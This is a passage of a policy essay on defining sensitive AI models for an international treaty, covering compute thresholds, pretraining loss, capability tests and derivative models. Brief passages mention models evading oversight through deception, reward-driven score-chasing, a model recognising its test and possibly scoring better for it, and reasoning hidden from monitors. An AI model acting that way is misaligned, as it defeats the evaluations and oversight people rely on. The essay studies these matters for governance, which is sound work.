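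Classifying the model gives officials one object to test and one developer to question, however many products use the model. But other components can create a danger that the model alone does not. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of their system had led the model to produce the material. The tools and source code that let Mythos Preview test its own attacks are also outside the model, so a rule on models would not cover them.

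A rule that covers only systems can leave a dangerous model unregulated. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's model at the time. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model. Similarly, a government might approve a chatbot because its filter blocks requests for help with hacking. The developer could then sell the same model without the filter.

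Drafters can't solve this by borrowing an existing definition. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Most of the official definitions derive from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and the OECD has changed what it means by "model". In 2019 it used the word for a representation of the system's surroundings. By 2024 a single OECD document used it in five ways, one of which covered any function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD said it deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system. That is reasonable in voluntary guidance, but a treaty has to assign duties.

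A draft agreement should define "model" and "system" and attach each duty to one of them. Tests for dangerous capabilities suit the model, with any filters switched off, while customer checks and incident reports suit the system.

### What twenty governments have written

Most governments have not made this distinction in their own rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the European Union. Seventeen of the 20 had definitions of general-purpose AI or a related class, 52 in total, while South Africa, Peru and Switzerland had none. Of the 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in the study, 59 contained provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it.

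Fifteen of the 20 binding instruments had no definition, compared with about half of the non-binding ones. About half of the 52 definitions described a model, and only four described a system in the sense used by the EU's AI Act. Eight used the word "system" but listed properties of a model, and another eight referred only to "AI" or "technology". Only the EU separated models from systems in binding law.

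A multilateral treaty that covered "general-purpose AI as defined in national law" would therefore give its parties different obligations, and some would have none. "Generative AI", the most common term in these documents, is a poor substitute because it usually refers to the kind of content a model produces rather than the range of things it can do. It includes even a program that only draws birthday cards. The one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, doesn't provide a suitable definition either. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, and Schwab and colleagues found that its risk provisions address AI in general rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models.

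The choice between model and system also determines which governments must act. Duties on models fall on developers, and for these twenty jurisdictions, most developers are abroad. Kenya can inspect a chatbot in a Nairobi hospital, but it can't order tests during a training run in California. A treaty could assign model duties to the states that host developers and system duties to every party. If the treaty refers only to "AI", a government with no developer may sign believing it has gained protection, while the host government believes it has promised only to regulate chatbots.

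The study excluded defence and national security, where rules are often unpublished, so it provides no evidence of how these governments define military AI. Its framework also draws partly on the EU's AI Act, which biases the comparison in the EU's favour.

### Weights, hosted access and outputs

Model weights are the closest thing in AI to a controlled item in an older treaty. They are files, and sending them abroad is a distinct event that a rule can prohibit. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed extending export controls to them. But Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that a foreign user can get much of the benefit of a model without holding the file, because hosted access may be enough to obtain controlled information.

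Classifying hosted access covers people who use a model on a provider's servers, although lawyers dispute how far existing export law applies to such services. Providers can screen customers, but customers can lie about who and where they are. A rule on access also has no effect on someone who already has the weights.

Classifying outputs is attractive because the harm often lies in the information itself. A plan for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The Law Reform Institute, working with an export control specialist, asked models from four leading American developers for information on several categories of military equipment. The testers used only straightforward questions, and every model produced material that probably counted as controlled in at least one category. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

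Sorting individual answers is impractical, though. Just Security explains that an expert may need hours to decide whether technical information is controlled, and that the answer also depends on the recipient. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. A model answering an anonymous user has to respond quickly and doesn't know the user's nationality. Many outputs, such as working exploits, also have both good and harmful uses. Drafters could still classify by output for a short list of things that almost nobody needs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

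### Large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead cover the large companies building the most advanced AI. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their proposal is for American law, and they estimate that five to ten American firms work at this level.

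Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that danger often doesn't come from a single model. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a test alone, but somebody could use them together. Other dangers come from the company's conduct rather than any property of a model, as when it guards a valuable algorithm badly or fails to notice a saboteur on its staff. They also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one.

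They think rules on uses are worse. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk paperwork for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. By their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on uses also come too late for some problems, such as a tendency to deceive that a model acquires in training.

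The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the technology, and officials without technical training can follow it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI firms to banks, whose actions can make their products risky overnight, whereas drugs rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory. Their approach would also let a regulator require a company to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, without deciding which of its models counted as new.

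Classifying developers by how much they spend works best for a handful of large private companies. It deliberately exempts small developers, which does little harm as long as dangerous abilities are expensive to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they don't have a very good answer if that happens. A dollar threshold is also harder to use in an international agreement, because salaries and electricity prices differ, so $1 billion buys more research in some countries than in others.

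Open-weight releases expose a larger gap. A rule on developers can make a company test a model before publishing it, but does not cover the people who download it. A firm with five employees could retrain the model to attack power stations while spending far less than $1 billion. This matters for any deal with China, whose companies publish the weights of many of their leading models.

State laboratories are probably the hardest case. If a company split itself up to stay below the threshold, courts could treat the pieces as one business under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these splits to be obvious in such a small industry. But this depends on accounts and on courts that can demand them, and a military programme may have a secret budget spread across ministries, universities and contractors. Negotiators could name government laboratories in the text and add up all the spending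 a state controls, but the other side would still have to discover that spending. Classifying developers is therefore much better suited to duties such as notification and sharing test methods, where missing a laboratory does limited damage, than to a ban.

### The work of building stronger models

The last option is to classify activities. Some researchers and AI company employees want to "pace" AI, which means deliberately slowing its development. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would do this by limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Their definition has to meet three requirements: restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow progress, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply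 it.

Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that leaves companies free to use computing for safety and for giving outsiders access to their models. It exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", though they suggest dropping either or both exemptions if they prove too hard to judge. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They largely ignore work that uses little computing.

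Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing and divide it among serving customers, running safeguards, capabilities research, other research and idle time. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. In their illustration, its share of a company's computing falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely.

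Accepting more false alarms makes sense for a cap like this, because misclassifying a project uses up some of the company's allowance but doesn't take a product away from a hospital or school. Safety research would bear much of the burden, however, because Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. A project that made models both easier to control and more useful would compete for the same small allowance as one that only made them more powerful, and the company might well cut the safer project first.

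A great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict which dangerous skill will appear. A limit on general improvement would have applied to Mythos Preview even though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The main weakness is hidden computing. Lifland (2026) observes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors effectively. Companies have begun to report their computing use voluntarily, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. Rival governments would want more evidence than a company's own report. Yet the logs that Larsen and Dean propose record who ran each job and with which code and data, which are the secrets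 that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to protect.

An activity-based rule also does not cover models that already exist. A company can sell a finished model or publish its weights without doing any more capabilities research, so an agreement meant to address today's models needs to classify the models as well.

### Models made from other models

Anyone who labels a model has to decide what happens to the label when someone changes the model. If a model is defined by its exact parameters and architecture, changing a single parameter creates a different model, and the label would no longer apply. On the other hand, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that requiring new disclosures after every minor change would be unworkable. An agreement can avoid both problems by setting a presumption about whether the label still applies, which test results can overturn. That presumption should depend on how the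 new model was made.

| Type of derivative | What it takes from the original | Sensible starting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained: further training changes the weights | Most of the weights and abilities, with some added or lost | Keep the label until tests show that the dangerous ability has gone |
| Compressed: the weights are fewer or less precise | Most of the abilities, in a smaller file | Keep the label until tests show that the dangerous ability has gone |
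| Distilled: a separate model learns from the original's outputs | No weights, but some of the abilities on display in the outputs | No automatic label; test it if the outputs were numerous or concerned the dangerous subject |

Retrained versions of a model classified as sensitive should keep that label, but officials need to test retrained versions of a model that was found harmless. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a common measure of progress, doesn't depend on the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Two models built on the same harmless base can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

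Compression mostly aims to keep a model's abilities while making it cheaper to run, so whoever compresses a model should have to show that its dangerous abilities are gone. Small size alone is weak evidence of that. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1 that beat many of the leading models of the time at coding and mathematics.

Distillation is a harder case because the new model contains no copied weights for an inspector to match, and its maker may have needed only hosted access to the original. Distillation can also transfer abilities across borders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because they would have weaker models to distil from. It would still be a mistake for models to automatically inherit the classification of any model they learned from.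 The web is full of text written by chatbots, so almost any new model has learned something from an older one. Beijing would also see a rule that labelled every model with an American ancestor as a claim on China's whole industry.

Whether to presume that retrained versions of a sensitive model are also sensitive depends on the duty attached to the label as well. Suppose volunteers publish 1,000 retrained versions of a sensitive open-weight model, mostly for tasks such as translation. If the label only requires a government to notify its counterpart about the family of models, one message can cover all 1,000. Under a ban, every business using one of the translation models would break the rules until somebody paid for a test. Drafters could reduce this burden by letting one test clear a group of versions made in the same way.

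For open-weight models, the timing of the decision matters more than any of these presumptions. A provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers at once, but each download of an open-weight model is a complete copy that runs without contact with the developer, so the developer can't update it or switch it off. Removing the original page stops new downloads there, but anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere, including in a country outside the agreement, so a recall would have to reach every copy.

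Classifying an open-weight model after release can still show defenders what to prepare for and oblige websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model, but it can't restore control over the weights. To control them, an agreement has to classify the model before publication, based on what it can do once users have removed its safeguards and retrained it.

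## Defining sensitivity by training compute

Under a training-compute threshold, a model is sensitive if training it took more than a set number of operations, such as 10^26. Officials who need to classify a model before its developer publishes it can apply this test earlier than any other candidate, because the developer has to plan and pay for the operations before training starts.

### Counting the operations

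A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. The six reflects what the chips do. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

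6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4% below a threshold of 10^26.

A treaty also has to specify which parameters count. Many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. China's DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the smaller parameter count and 6 × 10^25 with the larger. Only the smaller result describes the computation the chips performed, but a hostile inspector could defend the larger one if the treaty said just "parameters".

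Inspectors can check the total training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of the chips' capacity in use. Ten thousand H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations if they used 8-bit numbers and ran at half their top speed. This method doesn't rely on the developer's figures for parameters and data.

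The formula covers only the first stage of training. The reinforcement learning that follows also uses compute, both to generate the model's many attempts at each task and to train it on them. If this stage added 5% to the example above, the total would pass 10^26. Some developers also use an older model to generate training data for a new one, and the formula leaves out the compute this takes.

A count of training operations also excludes the computing a model uses when it answers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on how much an AI agent may spend changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model just under a training threshold may therefore outperform one just over it if its user pays for more computing.

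### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, as does a decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which also applies other criteria. The 9.6 × 10^25 model would therefore be subject to the EU's extra duties, but the other three laws would not cover it unless later training took its total past 10^26.

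Proposals for treaties differ much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds thresholds in four. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other three, also from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

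| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17 operations a second, ban above 10^19 |
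| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18 operations a second, ban above 10^20 |

The speed limits are meant to stop anyone from reaching the banned total quickly. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^17 operations a second takes roughly 100 chips, and reaching 10^20 takes roughly 100,000. A data centre running constantly at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. At Aguirre's maximum it would need less than four months, leaving other governments far less time to notice and respond.

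### A draft treaty built on compute

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which their draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training compute limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Officials can then enforce the ban on superintelligence by measuring training compute.

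The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The draft sorts training runs into three bands:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first report the run and hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if worrying abilities appear.
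- Above 10^24, training is banned, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations in training, and people had downloaded many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using those copies, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

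The draft also specifies how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, since an operation on 8-bit numbers takes less computing than one on 16-bit numbers. Developers must report the total in the format they used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a company can't halve its count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

To make the limits enforceable, governments would have to place every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site, have fast enough links between them, or work together on the same job. The rule also covers groups of slower chips whose combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident.

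Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, using 8-bit numbers at half their top speed. In one year, the cluster could therefore perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model with 20 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens. This total is half the banned amount but 50 times the amount that requires inspectors. The owner would be breaking the rules from the second week, but the cluster would still be unmonitored.

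The draft may also have a loophole, because it sets its limits per training run and doesn't make clear whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. An owner could argue that 50 week-long runs, each just below 10^22 FLOP, were all legal, even though together they produced one model. The EU's law refers to cumulative compute, which is the safer wording.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

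### The case for a compute threshold

The fullest defence of such thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written when bigger training runs were the most visible source of progress. The paper argued that compute was the best measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserved attention. Compute tended to rise with a model's capabilities and therefore its risks, developers could calculate it before training, and outsiders could check it. The paper proposed using compute only as a first filter that would trigger notification and testing. The test results would then determine any further restrictions.

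Defining sensitivity by training compute has strong advantages for an agreement between rivals. Two governments that disagree about what counts as harm can still agree on how to calculate the number of operations used in training. Neither side has to reveal what its models are for, though checking the count may expose other secrets. The definition also avoids a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan identified with rules based on dangerous abilities, which give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company can't lower its operation count by declining to test for hacking. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for four months is also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can detect most facilities of that size unless they are deliberately concealed.

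A first filter can tolerate many false alarms, because a later test will clear the harmless models. Misses are much worse, because a model that the filter misses is never tested. The case for using training compute as the first filter therefore depends on whether dangerous models require a lot of it.

### Doing more with less

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 training operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that some had used far fewer. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes McCandlish as warning that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and as saying that relying on it had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation.

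Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has urged a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible, since it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

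The disclosure doesn't reveal which models were below the line. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" models could be below the line even if the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, were above it. Even so, outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute of Anthropic's models. A rival government relying on such estimates could have wrongly accused Anthropic of crossing a compute threshold.

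Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own work. Compute would still matter a great deal, but companies would use it for experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning across many projects. A threshold for individual models would capture little of that compute.

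Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary. Scher and colleagues use a historical figure of threefold a year, meaning that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds annually. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models over time, and estimates about sixfold a year. The table applies both rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The last column shows how many H100s would be enough to train it in four months.

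| Years from now | Operations, at threefold a year | Operations, at sixfold a year | H100s needed, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |

If the compute needed to train a model with the capability falls sixfold a year, such models would slip under a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations almost at once, and under one of 10^25 within two years. After three years, the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored could train such a model in a year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it would be nearly five years before 16 chips could do so.

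These rates are averages, and the actual decline may be less smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Companies also keep many of their improvements secret, so a criminal group or a lagging state would get them later than the table implies, unless someone published or stole them.

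The draft treaty's compute limit has already lost some of its safety margin. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^24 operations because they expected dangerous models to need more than that with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a buffer against better ones. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art as of August 2025, used 3 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen months later, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of about 4 × 10^24 at that time if efficiency had grown threefold a year, or 10^25 if it had grown sixfold. At either rate, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. To address this, the draft also bans research into more efficient training, but the compute limit then depends on a research ban that is much harder to enforce.

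### Catching too many models and missing small ones

One response is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but a lower threshold covers more models. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure, so the 10^26 range may be too high if other developers have also learned to do more with less compute.

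Epoch AI draws the opposite lesson from its own projections: regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising the threshold keeps the list of models short, but efficiency gains mean that developers can produce the same dangerous skill with less and less training compute. No single threshold can therefore exclude ordinary models and still catch every model with such a skill.

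Two governments could handle 300 notifications over several years, particularly if each contained only a few standard facts, but testing 300 models in depth would be expensive. A low threshold therefore suits notification, while testing suits only the models that officials have a specific reason to worry about.

Specialised biology models pose a different problem because they can be useful in a narrow field without being large. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. This doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but another developer could include them without noticeably increasing the operation count.

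Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set two reporting thresholds for training compute, 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the approach is still useful. A treaty could set a low threshold that applies only to models trained mainly on a specified kind of data. Few models are trained mainly on biological sequences, so a low threshold for them would flag few harmless models. The approach works less well for hacking, because almost every general-purpose model is trained on computer code.

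### Pretraining loss as a substitute

If efficiency is the problem, measuring the result of training might work better than measuring the compute used. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss without using more operations, so a limit based on loss would catch improvements that a compute threshold misses.

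*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. The tester gives the model part of a text and notes the probability it assigns to the token that comes next. The tester repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

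Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's scores and suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Loss is useful because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may help them anticipate skills that nobody has written a test for yet.

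OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The loss is 0.761 for OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased one. If the recent trend continued from the unreleased model, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in two and a half months and leave it about six weeks later. Negotiators would have little time to agree on a limit before it applied.

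Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but argued against using loss as the limit. One objection is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces the comparison, which uses Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
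|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. This mismatch between loss and capability is the most damaging of Kaplan's points, because a limit on loss alone would have wrongly stopped some real products and wrongly allowed others. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

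Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, perhaps by changing how it winds down the first stage of training or by adding a second training goal. Customers pay for capable models rather than for low loss, so a company that wanted a poor capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, agrees that deliberately sabotaging the loss would be easy, but considers loss harder to manipulate than most other measures. For an agreement between rival governments, deliberate sabotage is the case that matters.

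The remaining objection is about safety. If a treaty capped only the first stage, companies would probably train smaller base models and then apply heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could produce worse-behaved models, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the models with larger and stronger base training behaved better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour.

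Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Four models from one company can't isolate the effect of base training, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts that finding but still considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger.

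A treaty would face another difficulty, because loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove much of the difference. Agreeing on the text would be harder. The United States and China would need a sample that no developer in either country had trained on, in an agreed mix of English, Chinese and computer code, and they would have to keep it secret from the companies being tested. OpenAI could use its own private code, but a Chinese company is unlikely to accept that sample, and OpenAI is unlikely to share it.

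## Defining sensitivity by tested capability

Training compute and pretraining loss are only indirect signs of what a model can do. Under a capability definition, a model is sensitive if it performs a specified dangerous task, or helps a person perform it, in a structured trial called a capability test. This definition can cover a model like Mythos Preview no matter how efficiently its developer trained it. Its drawback is that testers need a finished or nearly finished model, so it can't stop anyone from training a dangerous one.

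### The American definition of 2023

A drafter looking for existing wording would probably start with "dual-use foundation model", a term from the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). This was Biden's order on AI, no longer in force. The term covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, learned from broad data and could serve a wide range of purposes. A model also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of the danger:

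- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A final clause covered models even if their developers released them with safeguards. A treaty should keep this clause, because anyone who steals the weights or downloads open ones can remove the safeguards. But the clause also means developers can't avoid the label by building better safeguards. This drawback is minor if the label only triggers a test, but serious if it triggers a ban.

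The rest of the wording is too loose for officials to apply. Two experts could examine the same model and disagree about "substantially", "powerful" or "easily", and the order attached no score to any of these words. Until officials could write technical conditions, the order used compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report to the government. The requirements about size and data also create gaps. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has enough parameters, but a lawyer could argue that DNA sequences are not "broad data".

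### Turning a danger into a test

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a more precise test of whether a model is dangerous, based on whether it provides skills, money or equipment that a person attempting harm lacks. A model might explain uranium enrichment perfectly but can't supply centrifuges, so a novice would remain far from a bomb. A state that already has centrifuges and engineers might gain more from the same explanation.

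A definition built this way has to specify five things. The table entries are examples, and delegations would have to negotiate their own.

| Element | Example for hacking | Example for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An intruder takes control of a hospital's network | Somebody releases a dangerous virus |
| Actor | A criminal group with two programmers and $10,000 | A person with one year of university biology |
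| Task | Take over a simulated network with ordinary defences | Complete the main laboratory steps with a harmless virus |
| Comparison tools | Public hacking software and existing open-weight models | Textbooks and the internet |
| Score that counts | Full control in at least 3 of 20 attempts | A success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than with the comparison tools |

The tested task should match whatever currently stops the actor. A written virology exam will overstate the danger if novices fail because they can't handle cells in a laboratory. It is more relevant if they fail because they don't know which steps to take.

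### Question sets, simulated networks and human trials

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, which evaluators can put to every new model within hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on studies of more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. According to CSIS, the institute found in 2025 that leading models beat expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests. Question sets measure knowledge but can't show whether someone could act on the answers. They are best for deciding which models need a more expensive test.

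To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators can build a practice network and let the model attack it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Evaluators can score such a test objectively, because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI ran this test 43 times, since a model may take a different route on each attempt.

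Tests of hacking ability also allow comparisons between countries. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays that small, a dangerous hacking skill that appears in a hosted American model will be available for download within about half a year. An agreement that restricted access to the hosted model would give defenders little more than those months to repair their software.

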